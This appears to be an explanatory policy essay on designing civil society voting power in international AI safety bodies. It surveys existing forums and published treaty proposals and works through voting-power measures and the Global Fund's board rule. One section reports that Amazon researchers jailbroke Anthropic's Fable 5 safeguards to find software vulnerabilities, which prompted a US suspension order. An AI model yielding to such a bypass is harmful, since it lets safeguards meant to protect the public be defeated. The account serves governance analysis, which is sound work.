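# Designing voting power for civil society in international AI safety bodies

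## AI oversight bodies and who votes in them today

A handful of bodies oversee advanced AI internationally, nearly all of them dating from 2020 or later. Governments run most of them, and companies, researchers and civil society take part to varying degrees. Civil society means organised groups that are neither government nor business, such as NGOs, trade unions, consumer groups and associations of affected people. The bodies hold conferences, publish scientific assessments and compare methods of testing AI systems. Some people would like an international body to go further and rule on whether a company may release a given system. Anyone drafting the charter of such a body would have to decide early on who holds the votes.

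In today's AI oversight bodies, governments generally make the decisions, and other participants can speak but not vote. Governments are the obvious candidates for a vote because states create international organisations and usually fund them. Companies know their own systems best, but they stand to lose money if a system is rejected. Safety experts, who hold seats for their technical competence in AI risk or evaluation and speak only for themselves, can interpret test results but are not accountable to any particular group. Civil society groups can claim to speak for people who will live with a system but had no part in building it, though someone has to choose which groups take part.

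### Evaluations and deployment decisions

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Evaluators first decide what question they want to answer and pick suitable benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They then try to draw out the system's full ability, a step called capability elicitation, because a model that does badly under a careless setup may do far better under a good one. Finally, they score the output and keep logs so that other people can look for mistakes. These steps come from *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, summarised new international guidance. The same page includes advice from the French institute, INESIA, to start from the decision that the test will inform and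 ask which results would change it.

That decision may be a deployment decision, which is a ruling on whether, when or under what conditions a company may release an AI system or keep it in use. For example, if an evaluation shows that a model can break into corporate networks without help, the deployment decision settles whether the developer may sell the model anyway, may sell it only to vetted customers, or must keep it in the laboratory. A body can have power over the evaluation but not the deployment decision, or the reverse.

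### From observer to veto

Non-state groups can take part in an international body in roughly five ways, which form a ladder of rising formal power.

1. An observer attends meetings and may speak if the chair allows it.
2. An adviser gives an opinion, which the people who decide may follow or ignore.
3. A non-voting member sits at the table by right, receives the papers and can usually raise items, but has no vote.
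4. A voting member counts in the tally, and can still lose every time.
5. A member with a veto can stop a decision alone.

Observers, advisers and non-voting members all have advisory power, which is the right to be heard before others decide. Binding power is the power to make, stop or suspend a decision without anyone else's consent. A veto holder has this power, while ordinary voters have something like it only when enough of them vote "no" together. The ladder ranks only formal power, so a widely trusted adviser may well have more influence than a voter who is always outvoted.

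A tripartite body divides its votes among three kinds of member, traditionally governments, employers and workers. A constituency is a defined group that chooses its own board members, as when trade unions elect the union member. A chamber is a group of members that counts its votes separately, and a decision may need its agreement to pass. Capture occurs when the interests a body is meant to oversee end up steering it.

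### UN forums and the AI summits

Civil society holds no binding vote on the evaluation or release of AI systems in the UN's two new AI bodies, the network of government AI institutes, the Global Partnership on AI, the AI summits or the AI for Good Global Commission, mostly because nobody in them holds such a vote. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the view of Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. He thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present political climate, which leaves AI to be governed by national rules and company policies. The EU regulates AI models, but its AI Act panels only advise. This finding does not cover the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 and whose voting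 rules would need a separate check.

The broadest of the forums is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), makes it a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss non-military AI for at most two days a year. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Civil society had a prominent speaking part. Chima gave *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) in the high-level governmental segment, on behalf of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of internet rights groups.

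The first Dialogue's written result was an 18-page summary by its two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September (Joris de Mooij, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, Center on International Cooperation, 2026). The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder job because its Co-Chairs must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The resolution requires them to take other stakeholders' contributions into account but not to answer them, and only states negotiate the text. That text will serve only as input to a later UN review. De Mooij argues that the openness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder to reach. Giving non-state groups votes in a forum of this size would not make agreement easier.

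The same resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appoints its 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They are the nearest thing the UN has to a group of AI safety experts, though their remit also covers the opportunities and impacts of AI. They produce one summary report a year, which the General Assembly specified should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs. Members can therefore gather evidence that a class of systems is dangerous, but they have no mandate to tell a government or company to withhold such a system. Their mandate also limits them to "existing research", so they do not test models themselves.

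The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, have no charter. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out that the series also has no central secretariat, no governing framework and no formal way of monitoring whether governments keep their promises. Each host decides who can attend. Paris had a steering committee that included non-state members, with variable effect. New Delhi had working groups and accredited civil society sessions, but the organisers kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which civil society receives more invitations to speak but has almost no part in setting agendas or making decisions. They advocate wider participation,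 which may colour their wording, but the exclusion in New Delhi is a concrete fact. It shows that an invitation does not guarantee access, because the host can restrict it on the day.

### The network of government AI institutes

The national AI safety and security institutes, which test models for their governments, know the most about evaluation of any of these bodies. Ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members described a forum for technical expertise and planned work on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries, but gave themselves no power over model releases.

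The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK is its coordinator. The change dates from a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and appears in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety" and emphasizes measurement, which fairly describes what the members do.

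In 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside industry leaders and civil society organisations, and completed their first best-practice document, the guidance summarised above. It addresses third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models. AISI describes civil society as present at the gathering but gives it no part in approving the guidance. The Canadian institute argued there for as much transparency as possible, but would still withhold details such as datasets on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. A future body that let civil society members vote on evaluations would have to decide whether they may see that material.

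Such guidance may matter more than its modest status suggests, because the choice of benchmark affects the verdict. Stokel-Walker reported from Geneva that technical standards bodies are already moving into areas that treaties do not cover. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a recommendation, F.748.44, which its backers present as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products). The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn it into a working test system. A group that can vote on a model's release but has no say over benchmarks could find the decision mostly settled before it votes.

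### Votes won and lost at the Global Partnership on AI

Civil society has come closest to having a vote at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose members are countries and the EU. GPAI carried out applied projects and published reports, and its rules created no legal obligations, so even at its height a vote there did not affect the release of AI systems. It still offers the best available record of what happens to non-state votes in an AI body.

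GPAI originally had a Council, in which only governments made decisions, and beneath it a Steering Committee of government and non-government representatives. An early GPAI FAQ lists five government and six non-government representatives on the committee. By 2022, GPAI's *Terms of Reference* listed six of each. The six non-government members were the chair of GPAI's expert group and one representative each for science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations. The committee voted only if somebody objected, and decisions then needed a two-thirds majority.

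With all twelve members voting, a two-thirds majority was eight votes. Six governments voting together therefore needed two experts to pass a motion, and six experts needed two governments, so each group could check the other. The civil society and labour members were in a weaker position because blocking a motion took five votes, so the two of them needed three allies.

The committee also had limited power. It drew up the work plan and assigned experts to working groups, but the governments' Executive Council had to approve the plan and kept "ultimate decision-making authority". The civil society member did not answer to a constituency of NGOs or vote on its behalf. Under the GPAI terms, governments appointed experts to the pool, experts took part as individuals, and those on the committee were supposed to represent the views of all GPAI experts. A committee list from GPAI shows a researcher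 at the European University Institute in the civil society seat.

The arrangement ended in 2024, when GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, had hosted GPAI's secretariat, but talks on renewing the hosting agreement failed in 2023. A working group of member governments proposed either keeping the structure with a secretariat elsewhere or merging with the OECD's own AI work, and the Executive Council chose the merger in March 2024. On 26 June, GPAI sent ministers the final plan and gave them until 28 June to comment, counting silence as approval (GPAI, 2024). The merger became public at a summit in New Delhi in early July, and the new partnership began with 44 countries (OECD, 2024).

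| | Under the 2022 terms | Under the 2024 merger plan |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | Council of member governments, by two-thirds if anyone objects | Plenary of member governments, by consensus |
| Steering body | Twelve seats, half of them for experts; two-thirds vote | Mixed membership; takes no decisions |
| Civil society and unions on the steering body | One voting seat each | May propose agenda items |
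| Civil society and unions at governments' meetings | By ad hoc invitation | Regular observers, up to ministerial level |

The merger gave civil society better access to meetings but removed its vote. The plan describes the non-state groups in the Plenary as observers "without decision-making powers", and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still gives them that status. The plan shows no sign of a dispute over how the non-state members had voted. The governments' listed priorities included keeping the GPAI name, adding more countries and making sure that operations served the members. Only governments could make decisions on the Council, which had approved the 2022 terms, and only governments approved the change. A group can lose its votes if others can rewrite the rules that grant them. Anyone negotiating for a civil society vote should therefore ask who can amend the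 charter, and by what majority, before arguing about the number of seats.

### The dispute over the AI for Good Global Commission

Who gets a seat became a public dispute in July 2026, when the ITU had just created the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) described it as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with politicians. It had 44 founding members, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Stokel-Walker also listed executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE among the members, and noted that the US and Chinese governments had stayed out.

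Stokel-Walker reported that civil society and academic voices were missing from the AI for Good Global Commission. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), 37 organisations and 11 individuals protested, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the former UN special rapporteur David Kaye. They were a little more careful than the press, writing of an "apparent absence of meaningful" representation and later of a "limited presence". The Commission's *About the Commission* lists civil society among the groups it brings together, but given the members reporters have named, that looks more like an aspiration than an account of the current membership. By August the Commission was also promising that new Commissioners would join.

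The signatories argued that a commission of politicians and executives is hard to reconcile with the ITU's history. Since the World Summit on the Information Society, more than twenty years ago, the ITU has helped maintain a model of internet governance that includes governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, made a more practical argument to Stokel-Walker. Groups that work directly with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from those whom AI harms, so a body without them learns of failures late. For an oversight body, this is the stronger argument because it concerns the quality of decisions as well as their fairness. It supports giving these groups a reliable way to be heard, but giving them a vote needs further justification.

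The signatories asked for independent participation in the Commission, structured channels for civil society expertise to inform its work, and a clear account of how the Commission relates to the UN Dialogue and the Panel. They did not ask for a vote. The Commission meets once a year, issues calls to action and cannot make rules, so a vote there would decide little beyond the wording of those calls.

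## Deciding which questions carry a binding vote

A charter that gives civil society a vote must specify which decisions the vote covers. An AI oversight body would make many kinds of decisions, and a group could reasonably have a binding vote on some and only an advisory role on others. Drafters should therefore decide which questions carry a binding vote before they allot seats.

### Five kinds of decision

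Most of the body's work falls into five kinds, which differ in the knowledge they require, how fast the body must act, how much secret information they involve and who is harmed by a mistake.

| Decision | Knowledge needed | Time available | Secret information | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting evaluation standards | Measurement science, plus a view on how much risk is tolerable | Months, with regular revision | Little, apart from hazardous test material | The public if standards are lax, developers if they are too strict |
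| Judging whether an evaluation was adequate | Detailed knowledge of testing | Days to weeks | A lot, including test items and logs | The public if a weak test passes, the developer if a sound one fails |
| Approving a release | Test results, plus a judgement of benefits against risks | Weeks | Some, both commercial and security-related | Users and bystanders if the system is dangerous, the developer and would-be users if a refusal is mistaken |
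| Suspending a system in an emergency | Whatever evidence exists that day | Hours | Often most of the evidence | Current users if the alarm is false, victims if the suspension comes too late |
| Passing budgets and rule changes | Knowledge of the organisation | Months, usually on a yearly cycle | Almost none | The body itself, and members who lose money or power |

Evaluation standards involve a view about acceptable risk as well as technical questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race towards AI far smarter than humans. They would have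 preferred a limit based on a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They chose a conservative number, which they call a guess, because they think setting the limit too high would do enormous damage.

Standards are the best place for a binding civil society vote. Engineers can estimate how capability grows with computation, but deciding how much useful AI to give up for a margin of safety is a different sort of judgement, and the people who will live with the result have as good a claim to make it as engineers do. The body also has months to decide on standards and can publish nearly all the material.

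The case for a binding vote is weaker when the question is whether an evaluation was adequate. That depends on whether the testers followed the standard, which safety experts can judge better than a consumer group or a trade union can. Civil society members have more to offer when the testers examined the wrong thing, for example by trying a medical chatbot only in English. But changing the standard would fix that gap for every later evaluation, so a vote on standards is worth more to these groups than a vote on each test report.

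Disagreement over votes is sharpest for release decisions, which combine technical evidence with a judgement about risk. A refusal can cost a developer a great deal of money, so the company and its home government have a strong reason to pressure whoever votes.

An emergency leaves no time for a ballot. A body can also lift a needless suspension later, but it cannot undo a cyberattack or recall a stolen model. Both points support letting one official or a small duty team suspend a system at once, then having the full membership vote on whether the suspension continues.

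Budgets and rule changes need little expertise and almost no secrecy, so the usual reasons for excluding civil society do not apply. But governments will expect to control the budgets they pay for. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the states on the governing council both fund the regular budget and adopt it. Rule changes matter more to non-state members, as the loss of their votes at the Global Partnership on AI showed. A civil society vote on standards should therefore come with the power to block amendments that would remove that vote.

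### The US order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government made a deployment decision about two commercial AI models within hours, without a vote by any public body. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general users, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

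At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. General users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

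Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and had used it to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described both accounts and found the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

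The procedure drew more criticism than the outcome. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issued the letter, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had used no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic had money at stake, but it did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set by statute and based on technical grounds.

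An international body could have helped most before 12 June, by setting standards. No agreed scale existed for the severity of a jailbreak, so neither side could show that the other had misjudged it. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, using four proposed criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily someone can find it. The criteria are sensible, but the partners Anthropic names are companies with products to sell, and civil society should help decide the score at which a product must come off the market.

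The episode also shows how to time a vote after an emergency. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change certain limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. Under the same rule for suspensions, the Anthropic order would never have come to a vote, because it lasted 18 days. A seven-day limit would have required a vote on 19 June. Seven days is a short time to gather evidence, but the first vote need only decide whether to extend the suspension for another week.

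Americans had some recourse, since members of Congress could question Kessler, but customers in other countries lost access because of a decision by a government that did not answer to them. That is a good argument for an international forum, but it is not enough to decide who should vote there.

Washington has since moved towards approving releases in advance. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, and the wider launch followed approval in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration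 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing in practice. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and asks for mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework by mid-October. Commerce also kept the power to restore the controls on Anthropic if the company fails to meet its commitments, DW reported.

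Court review and an override are worth copying internationally because they let a government act quickly, without a vote before every decision, and still hold it accountable for what it does.

### Four proposals for an international body

Published designs divide voting power very differently. Scher and colleagues would keep every vote with states. Their Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, because an agreement can adapt faster when few parties have to approve a change. The Council would decide by consensus. Beneath it, a technical body would monitor AI training, keep a list of permitted methods, and order pauses when a model behaved worryingly. Any single Council member could veto that body's decisions.

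Training runs of intermediate size would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could refuse to let a run begin, but either could also cancel the technical body's order to pause one, so these vetoes do not always favour caution. Civil society has no seat on the Council or in the technical body. But the Council could invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive material without voting, and a charter could extend the same terms to cleared civil society members.

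In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, recommends putting states in charge of the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed. This is his own recommendation, not the organisation's charter. States would agree a framework treaty and add binding protocols as consensus grew. Affected communities, technology developers and member states would have an equal voice on a civil society advisory council modelled on the International Labour Organization.

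The comparison with the ILO makes Huang's council look more powerful than it would be. Employers and workers vote on the ILO's decisions, whereas the council would only advise. Huang also describes the ILO as giving each of its three groups one vote, when governments have two for every one held by employers or by workers. He warns that "influence without authority remains structurally limited", and his example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI development, which gathered over thirty thousand signatures and produced debate but no regulation. The warning also applies to his council, although its formal place in the procedure would give it a firmer footing than a petition. Civil society may have a better chance of getting votes in the separate facility he proposes for evaluating advanced models, since that facility would have its own protocol and voting rules.

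Judit Bayer's 2025 *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* divides power by subject. The organisation would have states, companies, researchers and civil society as members and deal only with catastrophic risks. States could veto its founding standards but not technical enforcement. Companies would help regulate access to powerful models but could not define the risk categories on their own. For emergencies, Bayer proposes a rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board that could convene within hours.

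The organisation would keep a registry of the online interfaces customers use to reach powerful models, and could remove a company that broke its principles. Bayer is right to separate accepting rules from enforcing them. A state can fairly refuse a rule before joining, but a government that could veto each enforcement action would protect its own companies. She is much vaguer about civil society's power. She calls civil society a "source of counterbalance" and proposes appeal rights and public comment periods, but gives no voting thresholds. Her proposed crisis units would draw on national authorities and scientific advisers, and she states no role in them for civil society.

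One Project, a group that campaigns for economic democracy, is alone in proposing to put members of the public above the technical staff. Its paper *How to Make AI Serve the Public* outlines a Global AI Assembly in which organisers would choose ordinary citizens by lottery, as courts choose juries, and brief them thoroughly. These citizens' assemblies would set binding goals and "red lines", meaning risks that no developer may take. An expert body would turn the goals and red lines into enforceable standards and answer to the assemblies.

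The precedents for binding decisions by citizens are weaker than One Project suggests. Ireland's assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, which it cites, made recommendations, and voters decided both issues in referendums. The French government and parliament were free to change the climate assembly's recommendations, and did, although One Project calls them binding. Both cases support giving citizens a serious advisory role, but neither tests a lottery-chosen body with final authority. Citizens chosen by lottery would also be a different group from civil society, because they would not represent organisations.

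None of the four proposals clearly gives an NGO or a trade union a binding vote on whether a particular system may be released. Drafters who want such a vote will have to write and defend the rule themselves.

### Arguments for and against a civil society vote

The basic argument for giving civil society a binding vote is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2023) observed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the psychologist Gary Marcus had both urged Congress to create an AI regulator without mentioning the public. It called for a global, democratic approach. Governments can reply that they already represent their citizens. That is a reasonable answer from a democracy about its own population, but it doesn't address foreigners who use or are harmed by its companies' products. Even so, the argument supports a say for people in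 general, because powerful AI affects nearly everyone and an NGO speaks for only some of them.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a separate argument in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, that advice alone changes too little. They write about military uses of AI research, and want communities exposed to harm to hold a veto. They argue that responsibility spreads across researchers, universities and funders until nobody has both the power and the duty to stop a project. Reviewers then write careful reports, which make it look as though somebody has dealt with the problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues add that consultation does not convey everything affected communities know about how systems behave in use.

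The paper illustrates the point with a simple model. If *n* actors share responsibility and each link between them holds with probability *a*, the enforceable share of responsibility is *a*ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*. With the default values of six actors and 0.95, the share is about 13%. The model defines the share as 100% when there is a veto, so it provides no evidence that vetoes work.

The proposal's nuclear precedent is also doubtful. It treats inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a kind of veto, whereas Bayer classes the agency's powers as monitoring and escalation to the UN. The proposed limits on the veto are more useful. A veto would apply only on grounds listed in advance, would have to be decided collectively, and could be appealed. These limits would make a civil society veto over releases much easier to defend, because a company would know beforehand what could stop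 its product.

Critics can fairly object that nobody elected the NGOs. Nobody elected the safety experts or most government officials either, but officials answer to someone who can replace them. An NGO with a binding vote would need to be equally accountable, for example to a constituency of organisations that chooses its representative and can remove them. Without that accountability, a vote gives public power to a private group based on its good intentions. The objection is serious, but it can be met by the way groups fill the seats.

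States may refuse to join a body that can outvote them. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to accept an agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests, and they want both the United States and China to join. But civil society could hold a few votes, enough to influence a close decision, while states keep a majority. Governments have accepted a much larger non-state vote at the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have voted since 1919 and which nearly every state has joined.

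One Project also replies that enough coordination among the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips would work. But a body without China would have little direct authority over Chinese developers. Binding votes are most likely to drive states away when they cover release and emergency decisions, where a vote could stop a national company's main product. The risk is much lower for standards.

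Secrecy creates a harder problem, because members cannot judge evidence they are not allowed to see. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers would show training code and data to technical staff under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. A charter could offer civil society members the same access after security vetting. They could then vote on the evidence but not explain their vote to the people they represent, which would remove much of the reason for including them.

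One Project replies that an assembly need not approve individual secret operations, just as the US Congress does not approve individual military missions. This works well for standards but does not help with a release decision that depends on a classified test. As a workable compromise, safety experts with security clearances could certify what the secret evidence shows, and civil society members could vote on whether the certified risk is acceptable. The members would then depend on the experts' honesty, so the body should let them choose some of those experts.

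Voting members share the blame for what the body does. An NGO that votes to approve a system will find it awkward to lead the campaign against that system a year later, and one that loses the vote may still seem to have endorsed the process. Advisers face a milder form of this risk, since companies and governments can cite a consultation as approval. Published dissents and a right to abstain help. It also helps if some organisations take seats while others stay outside to criticise, although few civil society groups have the staff to do technical work on advanced AI. A group that wants both influence and independence could accept a binding vote on standards, where it would be defending a general rule, and decline one on individual releases.

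## Measuring how much power a seat carries

A binding vote on standards can carry a great deal of power or almost none, and the number of seats is a poor guide to which. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* gives the example of a shareholder with 51% of a company's stock, who has all the power at a meeting that decides by simple majority because the other 49% of the votes can never change the outcome.

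Small members can also have more power than their share of the votes suggests. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a motion needs 51, any two of them can pass it, so the member with 2 votes has exactly as much power as a member with 49. If the threshold rises to 67, a motion passes only when both large members agree, and the small member has no power. A civil society negotiator who wins 15% of the seats before anyone has settled the threshold doesn't yet know how much power those seats carry.

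### Three measures of voting power

Political scientists measure a seat's power by listing every way the members could vote. If *n* members each vote "yes" or "no", there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of votes. The motion passes in *w* of these combinations. A member has a "swing" in each combination where the motion passes with that member's "yes" but would fail without it, and *s* is the member's number of swings.

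The Banzhaf measure takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose had already defined it in 1946, as *Voting in the European Union* notes. It is the chance that a member's vote changes the result if all the others vote at random, as though each of them tossed a fair coin:

Banzhaf power = *s* ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

The exponent is *n* − 1 because only the other members toss coins.

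The sociologist James Coleman was more interested in whether a body can act at all, and who can stop it. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed both questions, and Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, sets out the formulas. A body's power to act is the share of all outcomes in which a motion passes:

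Power to act = *w* ÷ 2ⁿ

A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing outcomes that the member could have sunk by switching to "no":

Power to prevent = *s* ÷ *w*

In the example with 49, 49 and 2 votes and a threshold of 51, there are eight outcomes and four of them pass. Each member has two swings, so all three measures are 50% for everyone. At a threshold of 67, only two outcomes pass and the power to act drops to 25%. Each large member can now prevent every motion (100%), and the small member can prevent none.

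Leech shows that Banzhaf power equals twice the power to prevent multiplied by the power to act. So a member can be very good at blocking proposals and still have a low Banzhaf score, because the body hardly ever passes anything for the member to block. Coleman also defined the power to initiate action, *s* ÷ (2ⁿ − *w*), which is the share of failing outcomes that the member could have rescued by switching to "yes". The powers to prevent and to initiate are equal under a simple majority with an odd number of equal votes, but under a supermajority the power to prevent is much greater.

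The Shapley-Shubik index, a well-known alternative, treats a vote as a contest over a prize that the winners divide. Leech explains that Coleman thought this did not fit most collective decisions, because a law or public good has the same consequences for each member no matter who voted for it, and members cannot bargain over shares of it. A ruling that keeps a model off the market is this kind of decision, so Coleman's measures suit an AI oversight body better.

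### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

Raising the voting threshold makes members less likely to be bound by decisions they oppose, but it also lengthens bargaining and causes more motions to fail. Economists usually credit James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock with the idea of choosing the threshold that minimizes the combined burden of unwanted decisions and bargaining.

The table uses the random-vote model to give a rough sense of how steep the trade-off is on a board with 20 equal votes and everyone present.

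| Rule | "No" votes that stop a motion | Chance that a motion passes | Chance that it passes when one given member votes "no" | That member's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (11 of 20) | 10 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 21.4% |
| Two thirds (14 of 20) | 7 | 5.8% | 3.2% | 44.9% |
| Two thirds (7 of 10) in each of two groups | 4 in the same group | 2.95% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Unanimity | 1 | About 0.0001% | 0% | 100% |

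Raising the voting threshold from a simple majority to two thirds cuts a member's risk of being outvoted by a factor of ten and makes the body about seven times less likely to pass a motion. Under unanimity nobody is outvoted, but if each member voted by tossing a coin, about one motion in a million would pass.

In *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives*, several insiders said that the larger health funds had balanced their boards so carefully between constituencies that decisions had become slow and inefficient. Interviewees also complained that big boards find it harder to agree on change. These are impressions, and people who want reform tend to find the existing board slow. But the complaints are consistent with the arithmetic, because each extra group whose consent a motion needs lowers the odds that it passes.

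The best threshold depends on the decision. An AI body can tolerate hard bargaining over evaluation standards, but not over an emergency suspension. Leech describes Coleman's example of a fire alarm, which any one person can pull. The threshold is a single vote, so the group's power to act is almost 100%, and each person has complete power to initiate and almost none to prevent. An emergency duty team could similarly let any one member suspend a system, but set a much higher threshold for extending the suspension.

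A high threshold also favours those who prefer the status quo. If releasing a model requires a vote, a civil society group with a strong power to prevent can block the release, but it can't use that power to take a model off the market.

### The Global Fund's rule, worked in full

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria finances health programmes in poorer countries, and civil society has votes on its governing board. The Global Fund (2022) sets out the rule in its bylaws. The board has twenty voting members with one vote each, plus eight members without a vote, and it must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and the votes fall into two groups of ten:

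- The donor group has eight seats for donors, one for the private sector and one for private foundations.
- The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries, one for NGOs from developing countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, and one for communities living with the diseases.

A motion needs two thirds of those present in each group. With all ten present in both groups, it needs seven "yes" votes in each, and four "no" votes in either group will stop it.

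The three civil society seats hold 15% of the votes and are one seat short of a blocking minority. If they vote "no" together, a motion passes only if all seven developing-country seats support it.

Three seats in twenty would normally carry far less power than this. If the Fund counted all its votes together and asked for two thirds, stopping a motion would take seven "no" votes, and civil society would need four allies instead of one. At the Global Partnership on AI, the civil society and labour members together needed three allies on a committee of only twelve. The Fund's civil society members are strong because they sit together in a small group whose consent every motion needs. If the Fund moved one of the three to the donor group, the other two would need two allies and the one who moved would need three.

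Under random voting, at least seven of a group's ten members vote "yes" in 176 (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) of 1,024 possible outcomes. Each group therefore passes a motion 17.2% of the time, and both pass it 2.95% of the time (0.172 × 0.172). An implementer seat has a swing when exactly six of its nine colleagues vote "yes", which happens in 84 of 512 cases, and the donor group also passes the motion. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a Banzhaf power of 2.8%. The same seat's power to prevent is 84 ÷ 176, or 47.7%, while its power to initiate is only about 1.5%. Every seat on the board has these same scores, whether its holder represents the United States or a network of patients.

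Attendance affects who can block a motion, because the rule counts only the members present. If one developing-country seat is empty, the other six can still pass a motion over civil society's opposition. If two are empty, eight implementers remain and a motion needs six of them, so civil society's three votes can block it. A meeting needs only a majority of each group to go ahead, so it can be held with six implementers, any three of whom can block. Members can send alternates, which makes absences less likely, but a charter that requires "two thirds of those present" should also specify who can fill in for an absent member.

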